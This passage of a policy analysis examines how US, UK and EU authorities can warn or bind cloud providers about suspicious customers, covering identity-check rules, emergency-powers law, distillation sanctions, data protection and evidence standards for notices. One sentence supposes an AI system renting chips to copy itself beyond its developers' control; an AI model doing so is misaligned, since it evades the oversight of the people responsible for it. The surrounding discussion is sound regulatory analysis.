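A customer who only ran stolen weights would be a harder case, because running them on rented chips months after the break-in does not compromise anyone's systems. The Secretary could argue that hosting the weights was part of the theft, which did compromise the developer's systems, but that argument would be much weaker if the customer had bought the weights from the thief.

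The draft mostly doesn't cover distillation, because it applies only to services on which customers can run software they choose, and a subscription to Claude or ChatGPT doesn't allow that. The Department of Commerce did intend to cover proxy services, which distillers use to hide their location, but only those with American owners or servers in the United States.

The draft also leaves a geographical gap because it excludes the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. A measure against a customer would bind a provider's parent company in Seattle but not a subsidiary incorporated in Singapore. The export rule of November 2026 covers large data centres in Singapore but not those in Virginia, so the two would complement each other fairly well. However, the export rule applies according to where a customer has its headquarters, while the special measures depend on what the customer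 has done.

### Identity checks, and the exemption from them

The draft would require every American cloud provider to have a written "customer identification programme". The provider would first find out whether a customer and its owners were all American. If they were not, it would have to collect the following:

- the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number
- the places where the customer would use the service
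- payment details
- the internet addresses used to reach the account
- for a company, every individual who exercised substantial control or owned at least 25%

The provider would verify this information before opening the account, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. This would apply to accounts of any size, including free trials. Egan and Heim wanted national identity numbers from the owners of large customers, but the department left these out because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

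Providers would also need a procedure for customers they could not identify. They might refuse the account, allow limited use under closer monitoring, or close it later. They would have to describe some form of redress for honest customers who failed the checks.

Official warnings play little part in these checks. When the department estimated costs, it assumed that providers would compare customers with government lists of known malicious actors, but the draft contains no such instruction.

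Warnings matter more in the draft's alternative to identity checks. A provider could apply for an exemption if it ran an approved programme to deter abuse. It would have to draw up red flags, and the draft lists alerts, other warnings and notices from law enforcement among the sources for them. The provider would then have to "respond appropriately", which could mean watching the account, contacting the customer, closing the account, or concluding that no response was needed.

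Of all American proposals, this comes closest to the standing duty that gives a FinCEN advisory its force. An exempt provider that received the September 2026 advisory could investigate an account and decide it was legitimate. But if the provider routinely ignored such warnings, the department could revoke its exemption, which would require it to identify all its foreign customers.

### What the revocation of the AI order removed

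The draft's training reports would have helped the government learn whom to investigate. A provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer whose training run could produce a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have given the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated amount of computation and the expected dates. It would also have described how the customer protected its model weights and any breaches in the past four years.

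The department left the technical definition of such a model for later. Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Biden administration later also used to control exports of model weights. Reports would have been required even if nobody suspected the customer. They would have covered only training, so they would have missed a customer who ran stolen weights.

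President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the authority the department had cited for these reports and the basis for making American providers police their foreign resellers' identity checks. Under that part of the draft, an official letter could have obliged a provider to act, because a provider that received evidence that a reseller was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account.

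Kelly and Saade noted that Trump did not alter his own 2021 order. The authority for identity checks by American providers, the exemption and the special measures therefore survived. The department might also argue that some checks on resold accounts survived, because the 2021 order mentions people who sublease cloud services. The department would still have to rewrite the draft before finalising it, unless the President issued a new order to replace the missing authority.

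### The case for checking cloud customers

Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that renting out computing power gives a government more control than selling chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any moment, while nobody can recall a chip from China. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would reduce the American share of the cloud market and encourage China to build its own capacity.

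Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would give providers profiles of high-risk customers, and the providers would report those who matched. The government could then order providers to refuse service to particular customers. This comes close to combining a general alert with a binding notice. Officials would revise the computing threshold as training methods improved. Egan and Heim also saw a use for the scheme unrelated to foreign governments. If an AI system tried to rent chips to copy itself, the provider would have to check that a legitimate legal entity was behind the account.

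Kelly and Saade, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology with some funding from Microsoft, supported only half of the department's plan. They concluded that identity checks would cost a great deal and reduce risk very little, and they preferred the exemption. The institute advised the department to make abuse-deterrence programmes the norm. It also asked for minimum standards, time for providers to build a programme, and a chance to correct faults before the department revoked an exemption.

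Their main proposal was a consortium in which providers would train a shared detection model without pooling customer records. Each provider would train a copy on its own data and send back only the changes to the model's weights. The consortium would combine the changes and return an improved model to every provider. This might make it easier to spot a hacker who spread work thinly across three clouds.

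Such a system could also produce accusations that nobody can explain. Kelly and Saade warned that it might attribute a technique to the wrong group, particularly if one state's hackers imitated another's, and that an attacker might corrupt the shared model with false data. A provider would have trouble justifying closing an account based only on such an accusation.

### Cost, privacy, evasion and lost business

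The Department of Commerce estimated that the whole rule would cost the industry between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The higher number includes every American telecoms reseller, though the department expected that most of them did not resell cloud services.

The estimate may still be too low for the largest providers. The department assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 covered accounts a year and spend about 20 minutes, or $39, on each. A provider that opened 100,000 a year would spend $3.9 million annually on this step alone. The department could not quantify the benefits, so its analysis does not show whether the benefits would exceed the costs.

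The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the fullest case against the draft in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*. It expected hackers to evade the requirements by using stolen payment details, hiding behind shell companies, or buying accounts that someone else had already verified. The Institute for Security and Technology added that hackers could recruit Americans to open accounts for them. Hackers can also use hijacked devices instead of renting servers. In 2024 American authorities disrupted a Chinese network of more than 200,000 such devices, including routers and cameras.

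The best reply is that a false identity still leaves evidence. Anthropic connected thousands of fraudulent accounts partly through shared payment methods, and the draft would have required cloud providers to keep such records. This supports recording payments and internet addresses more than it supports inspecting passports. ITIF was right that the government had published little evidence that the scheme would work, and the department's analysis contained none.

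ITIF warned that copies of identity documents would attract thieves, and that sending customer records to the government could conflict with American and European privacy law. It also pointed out that providers can't identify foreign customers without asking Americans for information too. The draft does require some information from every prospective customer.

The objection to sending records to the government applies mainly to the training reports. Providers would have kept the identity records and sent the department descriptions of their procedures and figures on unverified customers. An investigator would still have needed legal process to get a particular customer's file. Revoking the AI order therefore removed the part of the draft that was hardest to defend on privacy grounds, though records could still be stolen from the providers.

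American cloud providers may lose foreign customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. ITIF thought European governments in particular would treat the rule as another reason to distrust American clouds. The department answered that the Secretary would consider competitive harm before imposing a special measure, but that doesn't address ordinary foreign customers' dislike of the identity checks. Egan and Heim's threshold is a better answer because it would exempt almost all customers other than developers of the largest models.

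ITIF also doubted the comparison with banks. Banks see the transactions they report, while cloud providers usually can't see what a customer is doing and have no equivalent of the banks' safe harbour if they mistake an honest customer for a hacker. ITIF suggested automatically exempting responsible providers and placing extra duties on those that tolerate abuse. This would concentrate the burden where it is most needed, but someone would have to decide which providers were irresponsible, and those providers would probably contest the decision.

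### The limits of the emergency-powers statute

Executive Order 13984 is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. Once the President declares a national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, the Act lets him block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The emergency behind this order dates from 2015 and lapses unless the President renews it each year.

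The Act suits special measures because it expressly allows the President to prohibit transactions and to require records of them, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Act also protects people from liability for what they do in good faith to comply with it. This would protect a provider that closed an account under a special measure, but not one that did so after reading an advisory.

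The Act does not let the President regulate or prohibit the import or export of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. Congress added this exemption in 1988 to protect books, films and similar works, and in 1994 extended it to any format or medium. In 2020, the Commerce Department tried to stop American companies from providing hosting and other services to TikTok. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, finding that they probably regulated the exchange of informational materials indirectly. President Biden withdrew the underlying order before an appeals court ruled on the question.

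A ban on renting servers to a hacking group should survive this objection, because the government would be targeting break-ins, not the movement of information. A ban on serving a foreign AI laboratory would be more vulnerable to it, especially if the laboratory used American servers to publish its models or run a public chatbot.

If the government used IEEPA to stop an American company from selling a customer access to a model, the customer could argue that the model's answers are informational materials, which IEEPA exempts from regulation. The Treasury's sanctions rules generally limit this exemption to works that already exist at the time of the transaction. A model's answer doesn't exist until someone asks the question, so the exemption might not apply under the Treasury's reading. No court seems to have ruled on that argument for AI.

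The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in another way on 20 February 2026, when it held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. It reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The ruling poses little danger to a ban on a named cloud customer, because the Act expressly gives the President the power to "prohibit" transactions. Three of the six justices in the majority also reasoned that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates powers of great economic importance. Opponents could use this reasoning against permanent identity checks on every foreign customer, but the department's estimate of what the checks would cost makes them hard to compare with worldwide tariffs.

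### A public list of companies that copy models

The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act (H.R. 8283) was written with distillation in mind, unlike the executive order and the draft. It would have the government identify foreign parties that copy American models without permission, name them on a public list and consider sanctions against them, including adding them to the Entity List.

The list would work as a notice even if no sanctions followed. A provider could search its records for the names, as it could after the September advisory, but would have no new duty to close accounts. A full Treasury sanction would generally bar Americans from providing any service to the company, or to businesses at least half owned by it. Unlike special measures, it would cover model access as well as computing power.

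Under the national emergency declared in 2015, the Treasury can already sanction foreigners for large thefts of trade secrets by computer. It is uncertain whether distillation counts as such theft, because a model provider sells its model's answers to the public, but a statute could settle the question.

Critics object that the bill relies on companies' terms of service and requires too little evidence. The first objection is serious because a company can change its terms at any time. If breaking them were enough, a private business would in effect decide what conduct could lead to government sanctions. Many terms forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competing model, and Elon Musk has admitted that xAI trained on OpenAI's output. It would be hard to justify sanctioning only foreign companies for the same conduct. Proof of false identities, disguised locations or stolen accounts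 would be a sounder basis for sanctions, and it would fit the large campaigns that the agencies described.

The complaint about evidence matters because customers and investors may abandon a company as soon as the list appears, even if officials later decide against sanctions. The September advisory included an openly licensed model among those Moonshot had allegedly copied, which is the kind of mistake a review before publication should catch. Congress could require specific facts about each company, as the Entity List does, and a chance for the company to reply before it is named.

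The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The AI Cyber Defense Act takes a voluntary approach, so a company can examine a warning and disregard it. This does less harm when the government is wrong, but a cloud provider with little reason to act could disregard an accurate warning just as easily.

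## Legal powers in the United Kingdom and the European Union, and notices that cross borders

American warnings often concern customers, resellers and servers outside the United States. Local law mainly determines whether a company in London or Dublin has to act on them. The United Kingdom and the European Union also have their own ways of warning providers, though neither designed them to deal with suspicious AI customers.

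### What the National Cyber Security Centre can send

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British counterpart of CISA, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, GCHQ may advise companies, individuals and the public on protecting information, in Britain or abroad. It may disclose information only as far as its work or a criminal case requires. Within those limits, the NCSC can publish an alert, name a suspect or write privately to one data centre, but it cannot force anyone to act.

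In August 2025, the NCSC joined American and other allied agencies in naming three Chinese technology companies that they linked to break-ins at telecoms networks. No British agency signed the September 2026 advisory on distillation.

The NCSC sends most of its private warnings through a free service called Early Warning. An organisation registers its internet addresses, and the NCSC tells it when one of them appears in reports of malicious activity. According to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK, enrolment rose by 52% in the past year, and the service matched and sent more than 50 million events in 12 months. That is too many for officials to assess each case before sending a warning.

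Early Warning is meant for victims, but a cloud provider that registers its IP addresses could also receive warnings about customers' servers that use those addresses. The provider would still have to find out whether the customer was a hacker or had been hacked.

### The British power to direct providers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers the binding power that the NCSC lacks. The House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Once the bill becomes law, ministers will still need secondary legislation to bring the power into force.

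The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, sets out two conditions for directing a company. The Secretary of State must consider that a compromise of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The direction can require the company to do or stop doing something by a deadline. The government's example is an order to investigate whether a hostile actor is present on a network.

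Ministers could direct cloud companies, medium and large managed service providers (firms that run other organisations' IT), and data centres. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* gives the threshold for a data centre as one megawatt of capacity, or ten if the centre serves only its owner. These thresholds are low enough to cover most sites that could train a large model.

It is less clear whether ministers could use the power against a customer. Suppose a tenant of a data centre in Slough breaks into the building's management system to copy another tenant's model weights. That compromises the data centre's own systems, so a direction to cut the tenant off would seem to meet the test. If the tenant instead uses rented servers to attack a hospital in Leeds, the compromised system belongs to the hospital. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*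 (2026) would tie the test more explicitly to a system connected with whoever receives the direction. Under that wording, ministers could more easily issue a direction to the hospital than to the company renting out the servers.

Distillation and running stolen weights fit this test poorly, as they do the American definitions of malicious cyber activity. It is also uncertain whether the bill covers model providers. To find out, two peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, tabled an amendment that would add AI products to the list of digital services. Lord Clement-Jones also proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, order a provider to restrict a dangerous model, though this was aimed at models that endanger essential services.

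The government's August amendments contain a second power, over "vendors". Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, reported that the government saw companies with links to hostile states as a "growing and serious" threat. For example, ministers could ban an electricity company from using a named supplier's software. The power protects buyers from sellers, so it could stop a British company from using a Chinese laboratory's model but not from renting chips to the laboratory.

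The vendor power protects the suspect somewhat more than the original power does. The minister would normally have to consult the vendor and give reasons in the direction, unless national security prevented it. Under the original power, the minister must consult the company that receives the direction and "any other relevant parties", who might not include the customer.

A provider that disobeyed a direction could face a penalty of £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher, and up to £100,000 for each day it continued to disobey. The minister could also order the provider to keep the direction secret, with a maximum penalty of £10 million for disclosure. The provider could ask a court to review the direction, but a customer who knew only that the account had closed would have trouble doing so.

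Ministers would also have a separate, gentler power, described in the UK government's *Power to direct regulators*, to tell regulators to advise a whole sector to adopt stricter security. Regulated companies already have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and a company that ignored the advice would find it harder to show that its measures met that standard. FinCEN's advisories get their force in much the same way. But the British duty is to protect systems, while a bank's duty extends to what its customers do with their accounts.

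The bill may do more to help officials learn about a theft. According to Business Quarter, companies would have 24 hours to give first notice of a significant incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report, even if their services had not been disrupted. The NCSC would receive both. If a thief copied model weights from a British data centre, the NCSC might hear about it in time to warn the companies most likely to rent the thief chips.

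### What European authorities can send and demand

The EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through their own laws, requires each country to have a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). These teams send early warnings about threats, vulnerabilities and incidents to the companies concerned, including cloud providers and data centres, in near real time if possible. They may also exchange information with their counterparts outside the EU, including personal data if data protection law allows.

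The CSIRTs only warn and assist, but separate supervisory authorities can give companies binding instructions and fine them. For the most important companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authorities could take action against a cloud provider for poor risk management if it ignored a credible warning about an attack on its own systems. As in Britain, the duty to manage risk does not extend to investigating what customers do elsewhere.

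NIS2's one identity rule requires domain name registries and registrars to collect and verify the names and contact details of people who register domains. The directive has no equivalent for cloud accounts, so a hacker may face a stricter check when registering a domain than when renting the server behind it.

The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office no power over a provider's individual customers, so the Office could not name a customer and order the provider to close the account. The Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require its provider to reduce a serious systemic risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It could also influence customer checks indirectly. The code of practice for the most capable models lists limiting access to vetted users as an example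 of a safety measure, and the Office could press for vetting if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to sell to anyone who could pay.

**Russian customers.** In October 2025, the EU used sanctions to prohibit companies from providing AI services to the Russian government or to organisations established in Russia. The ban covers access to models and to platforms for training, fine-tuning or running them. It also covers quantum computing and high-performance computing, including rented AI chips. Companies may not provide these services indirectly either, such as through a reseller in Kazakhstan.

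A company is not liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the sanctions. A notice can remove that defence. If a CSIRT tells a Dutch cloud provider that a customer in Almaty is buying for an institute in Moscow, the provider has reasonable cause to suspect a breach, even though the warning is voluntary. A red-flag letter has the same effect in American export control.

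The EU has no comparable ban on AI services to Chinese companies. It can freeze the assets of named hackers under a cyber sanctions regime created in 2019, subject to the rights of defence that its courts established in the *Kadi* judgments.

### How data protection law limits a provider's response

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's similar version apply when a provider handles personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. A director's name or an administrator's email address is personal data, and an IP address often is too, but a company's name is not.

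The provider needs a **legal basis** to search its records. A legal duty is the simplest, but it has to come from EU or national law, so an American order does not count. A provider acting on an American warning will usually rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the customer's. The GDPR's introductory text lists fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, so a provider can fairly easily justify searching its logs for signs of an attack.

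Volunteering the results to the police is harder to justify. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial company cannot, in principle, treat sharing data with law enforcement as its own legitimate interest. A provider that is the victim has a better argument, because it is protecting its business. British law has become more permissive, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 recognises crime prevention and national security as interests that a company need not weigh against the customer's, although the processing must still be necessary.

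**Suspected offences.** Stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences. A company may process such data only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. British law applies these rules to allegations as well as convictions, and allows the processing if it is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts. EU countries have different exceptions. A cautious provider would record what it saw, such as 2,000 failed logins in an hour, and would not label the customer a hacker just because an agency had done so.

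A provider might load a notice's red flags into software that suspends every account above a certain score. The GDPR generally prohibits decisions made solely by software if they have serious effects on a person, with exceptions for consent, legal authorisation and decisions necessary for a contract. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. On that reasoning, a provider could still breach the prohibition if an employee approved whatever the software recommended. The 2025 British act relaxed the prohibition but kept the customer's right to human intervention. These rules would protect individuals, such as a freelance programmer, but not limited companies.

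**Sending records abroad.** An Irish subsidiary can usually send customer data to its American parent under standard contract terms, or through the EU–US Data Privacy Framework if the parent has joined it. The framework does not cover sending the data directly to the FBI. Under the GDPR, a demand from a foreign court or agency is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The other grounds for a transfer are narrow. The EU's Data Act of 2023 adds safeguards for non-personal data held in the cloud, which could include a company's model weights.

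### A warning about a programmer in Lyon

Suppose the FBI privately warns a cloud provider in Seattle that one of its accounts belongs to a hacker. The account holder is a freelance programmer in Lyon who bought the service from a reseller in Manchester. Her servers are in Frankfurt, and the provider's Irish subsidiary runs them.

| Company | Does the FBI's warning bind it? | What it may share |
|---|---|---|
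| American parent | No | Technical signs of the threat with other companies; customer records with the FBI, generally only after legal process |
| Irish subsidiary | No | Account activity with the parent and the reseller, if it has a legal basis |
| British reseller | No, though its contract with the provider may require it to help | The customer's identity and payment details with the provider, if it has a legal basis |

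The parent company would probably pass the warning to Frankfurt. It can tell its subsidiary to investigate, and the subsidiary can use its contract to get the customer's details from the reseller. A formal American order might achieve less, because the Commerce Department's draft special measures would not cover a foreign subsidiary, and the new export rule on rented chips would not apply to a French customer with no parent company in China or another embargoed country.

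Officials in two EU countries might also be involved. If the provider takes its European cybersecurity decisions in Dublin, NIS2 makes Ireland responsible for supervising it, even though the servers are in Germany. The German CSIRT could still pass on a warning. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the British government has proposed restricting international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. Under that proposal, a British regulator could send details to Dublin or Washington, but not to Singapore.

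If the FBI wants the programmer's files, it can get a warrant against the parent. The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that American legal process covers data an American provider controls, wherever the provider stores it. The parent might therefore have to produce files that the GDPR forbids its subsidiary to send based only on the warrant. The FBI could avoid this conflict by asking the Irish authorities for help, but such requests can take months.

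The programmer would have several places to complain and might not get a full answer from any of them:

- **The reseller.** Her contract is with the reseller, which may know only that the provider closed the account. Her claim would depend on the contract's terms, including which country's law applies.
- **The provider.** The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. They must also disclose any use of automation in the decision. This might not reveal the FBI's part in it.
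- **Data protection regulators.** She could complain to the French regulator, which would normally involve its Irish counterpart. A complaint about the reseller would go to the British regulator. She could also ask each company for a copy of her data, but national law may let them withhold parts that would harm an investigation.

If the NCSC had sent the warning, she could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases against the British intelligence agencies. She has no obvious equivalent route for a complaint about the FBI, because a foreigner abroad probably cannot rely on the First Amendment.

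### The State Department's cable

Governments also warn one another directly. The State Department reportedly sent a cable about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in April 2026, more than four months before the joint advisory.

A diplomatic cable is an instruction to the department's own staff. It does not oblige a foreign government to do anything, and it has no legal effect on a cloud provider in that country, so the government could not use it to make a provider close an account. If the diplomats persuaded a government to act, it would have to use its own powers. Britain could have published an NCSC advisory, and an EU country could have sent a warning through its CSIRT.

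Diplomatic warnings can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If five governments had repeated the accusation after hearing it from American diplomats, a provider might have treated this as five independent confirmations of a claim that came largely from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that passes on a warning should therefore say whether it has evidence of its own.

### Chinese law against complying with foreign sanctions

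A provider with business in China may face legal risk there if it complies with an American notice. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, foreign states' "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. A Chinese company harmed this way can sue for damages in a Chinese court. Under separate rules from the same year, the Commerce Ministry can prohibit compliance with particular foreign laws, though companies can apply for an exemption.

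In May 2025, BIS issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. The ministry replied that anyone who implemented the American measures, or helped to, might be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

Other Chinese laws bar a company from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. A provider that found a suspect's records on a server in Shanghai could therefore be in the same position as the Irish subsidiary served with an American warrant.

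The customer could instead be the French subsidiary of a Chinese AI company, rather than the programmer in Lyon, and the provider could also have an office in Shanghai. If BIS required a licence to keep serving the customer, the provider would risk American penalties for continuing without one and a Chinese lawsuit for stopping. European law would not add to this conflict, because the EU's own blocking statute, which forbids compliance with certain foreign sanctions, covers American measures on Cuba and Iran but not export controls on AI.

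If an advisory is non-binding, the provider can more easily present the closure as a commercial decision under its own terms. That argument would be more convincing if the provider's records showed a false identity or a disguised location and it had closed other customers' accounts for the same reason, and less convincing if the advisory was the only document on file. Even good records might not persuade a Chinese court, and few such cases have become public.

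The size of the risk depends on how much business the provider has in China. Anthropic does not sell there, so it has relatively little to lose. Microsoft and Amazon offer cloud services in China through local partners, so a court or ministry there could do them more harm. They also run two of the world's largest clouds, so an American notice about a Chinese customer would achieve much less without their cooperation.

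## Deciding when to issue a notice and what it should say

An agency that suspects a customer and can lawfully warn providers must still decide whether its evidence is good enough, whether to name anyone, whether to publish the notice, what to ask of providers and when the notice should lapse. American law leaves most of these decisions to the agency's judgement.

### How strong the evidence must be

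The evidence an agency needs should depend on how much harm the notice would do if it were wrong. Let B be the good done by acting against a guilty customer, H the harm done by the same action against an innocent one, and p the agency's estimate of the probability of guilt. Acting does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is above H / (H + B).

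Suppose an identity check takes an innocent company an afternoon, and this harm is a tenth as large as the benefit of catching a guilty company. The threshold for a check is then a 1/11 probability of guilt, or about 9%. If closing an innocent company's account does four times as much harm as closing a guilty one's does good, the threshold for closure is 80%. Nobody can measure these harms and benefits precisely, and the formula leaves out rights such as the chance to reply. But it suggests that evidence can be strong enough to justify a check without being strong enough to justify closing the account.

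The following standards are a proposal, not current law.

| Notice | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General alert about a pattern | Several confirmed cases, and some idea of how often honest customers behave the same way | It accuses nobody, but many customers may face checks |
| Confidential notice requesting a check | Specific, credible facts about the customer | The provider can test the suspicion before anyone suffers much |
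| Public advisory naming a party | Guilt very likely, from at least two independent sources | Publicity does damage at once, and a correction rarely undoes it |
| Order imposing checks or conditions | The finding the statute requires, with a written record that a court can review | The provider cannot decline |
| Ban | Guilt very likely, an established pattern, and a reason why conditions would fail | The customer loses the service |

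Investigators must certify that they have credible evidence before banks will privately search their own records, and the committee behind the Entity List needs specific facts to list a company. Oddly, no statute sets an evidence threshold for accusing a company in a public advisory, although the accusation may drive away customers and investors.

An urgent threat can justify issuing a notice on weaker evidence. If a customer is using a rented server to attack a hospital, for example, the benefit of stopping them immediately is much greater. This supports a temporary suspension better than a permanent one, since the agency can gather more evidence while the suspension is in place.

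### Likelihood and confidence

*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets rules for how American intelligence analysts express uncertainty. They must explain how likely something is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) gives the percentages that correspond to the terms for likelihood.

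| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence depends on the logic of the argument and the quantity and quality of the sources. If a single informant says that a software company is a front for a military laboratory, an analyst might call this likely, with low confidence. An analyst can also be highly confident that the chance is roughly even, when there is plenty of good evidence on both sides.

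The likelihood and the confidence level both affect what a provider should do. "Likely" falls short of the 80% threshold in the example above, so it would support checking an account but not closing it. Low confidence means that new evidence could change the judgement, which is a reason to look for more evidence before acting.

The confidence levels are less standardised than the percentages. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, the directive didn't define them, so agencies have used them inconsistently. An agency writing to a cloud company should therefore explain the basis for its confidence. The directive also asks analysts, where appropriate, to identify what would change their minds. If the agency writes that audited accounts showing real customers would weaken its suspicion, the provider knows to request those accounts.

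The September advisory used "likely" only when describing what Beijing knew, and stated as fact that the six companies had distilled American models. The agencies could have helped by giving a confidence level for each company, since their evidence was presumably better for some than for others.

### Naming a party or describing behaviour

Naming the suspected customer in a notice gives providers something easy to search for and directs suspicion away from similar companies. It also gives the accused a specific allegation to answer. But a name does little to help providers find customers who buy through proxies, and it can match the wrong party. A provider that searches its records for "Moonshot" might find a British company of that name that works against violent extremism.

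A notice that describes suspicious customers without naming any can help providers catch a front company that nobody has identified yet, but every honest customer who fits the description may face a check. Suspects can also learn what to avoid from a precise public description. If agencies publish that they look for accounts with no idle periods, a distiller can program its accounts to stop at night.

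Naming a suspected customer works best when the customer uses its own identity or has owners the provider can trace, while describing suspicious behaviour works best when the customer hides its identity. An agency can do both by publishing the general pattern and sending the names, payment details and exact thresholds to providers privately. It should not use nationality as a substitute for behaviour, because a notice about "accounts with Chinese owners" would include many honest businesses and miss a proxy company registered in Delaware.

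### Publishing, and the Traffic Light Protocol

A published notice reaches small resellers that the agency has never heard of, and it lets outsiders find mistakes, such as the impossible release dates in the September advisory. But publishing also alerts the suspect, and the agency cannot take the notice back.

Public documents also reach many people who can't use them. The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reported that the agencies intended their advice for network defenders across the AI industry. Two days after publication, WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for water utilities, passed it on to its members. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) noted that the subject was outside the sector's usual concerns and suggested that utilities ask their AI vendors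 how they detect account abuse. Sharing the advice this widely did no harm, but a cloud company trying to find one customer needs more specific information.

A private notice is better when the evidence is still thin or the investigation is ongoing. But neither the customer nor anyone outside can correct mistakes in it, so someone in the agency who did not work on the case should review the notice before it goes out.

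Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to mark who may pass a warning on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. The current version dates from August 2022, according to *System for classifying sensitive information*.

| Marking | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the named recipients |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
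| AMBER | The same, plus clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

TLP is a convention, so ignoring a marking is not in itself illegal, but a recipient who does so loses the sender's trust. The September advisory was marked CLEAR.

AMBER is poorly suited to cloud providers. It lets a recipient share a warning with clients who need to know, which makes sense for a security firm that has to protect its clients, but a cloud provider's clients include the suspect. The need-to-know condition should stop the provider from forwarding the warning to the suspect. It is less clear whether the provider may send it to a reseller, which may be the only company that knows who the suspect is, or may be working with the suspect. *Traffic Light Protocol* requires the agency to specify AMBER+STRICT if it wants the warning to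 stay inside the recipient's organisation.

The opposite problem arises when a reseller receives the AMBER notice. The provider it buys from holds the activity logs, but the reseller can't forward the notice because the provider is its supplier, not its client. An earlier version of the rules, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, required recipients to get the source's explicit permission before sharing more widely, and getting it could take days. The agency can avoid both problems by listing the companies that may see the notice.

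### Protecting sources

An agency may know that a company is a front because it has read the company's email or recruited one of its directors. If the notice repeats something that only a few people knew, the company can work out who talked. The director might go to prison, and the agency would lose its source.

A provider can search for a payment card without knowing how the agency got the number. The agency's reasons for suspecting the customer become important after a match, when the provider has to decide what to do about the account and the customer may want to challenge the decision. Secrecy therefore tends to harm the accused customer more than it hinders the search.

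An agency can often use secret evidence to find evidence it can release. For example, an intercepted email might lead an analyst to a public company register showing that the customer and the laboratory share a director, and the agency can then cite the register in its notice. The agency can also describe its sources without identifying them. ODNI encourages short source summaries that explain the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence. "One source with direct access, partly confirmed by company records" would help a provider much more than "intelligence indicates".

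When the agency can't release enough information for a provider to tell the suspect from an innocent customer, it shouldn't ask the provider to restrict anyone. It could instead ask the provider to keep its records while the agency looks for evidence it can share.

### What to ask for, and for how long

The mildest request is to preserve records, which barely affects the customer and saves logs that might otherwise disappear within weeks. American law already makes this request binding. Under the Stored Communications Act, a provider must keep existing records for 90 days if a government body asks, and for another 90 if the body renews the request.

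The notice should next ask the provider to check something specific, such as who owns the company or what it uses a particular server for. The agency should usually leave any decision to restrict the account until the provider has the answer. A vague request to take "appropriate action" encourages a nervous provider to close the account, because losing one customer usually costs it less than an investigation.

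How long a notice should last depends on the information in it. Cloud providers constantly reassign internet addresses, so a suspect's address may belong to another customer by the next day. An address listed without a date and time can therefore point to the wrong customer. A payment card may stay with the same person for years, though thieves also use other people's cards. A notice that names a company can become outdated if the company changes owners but keeps its name.

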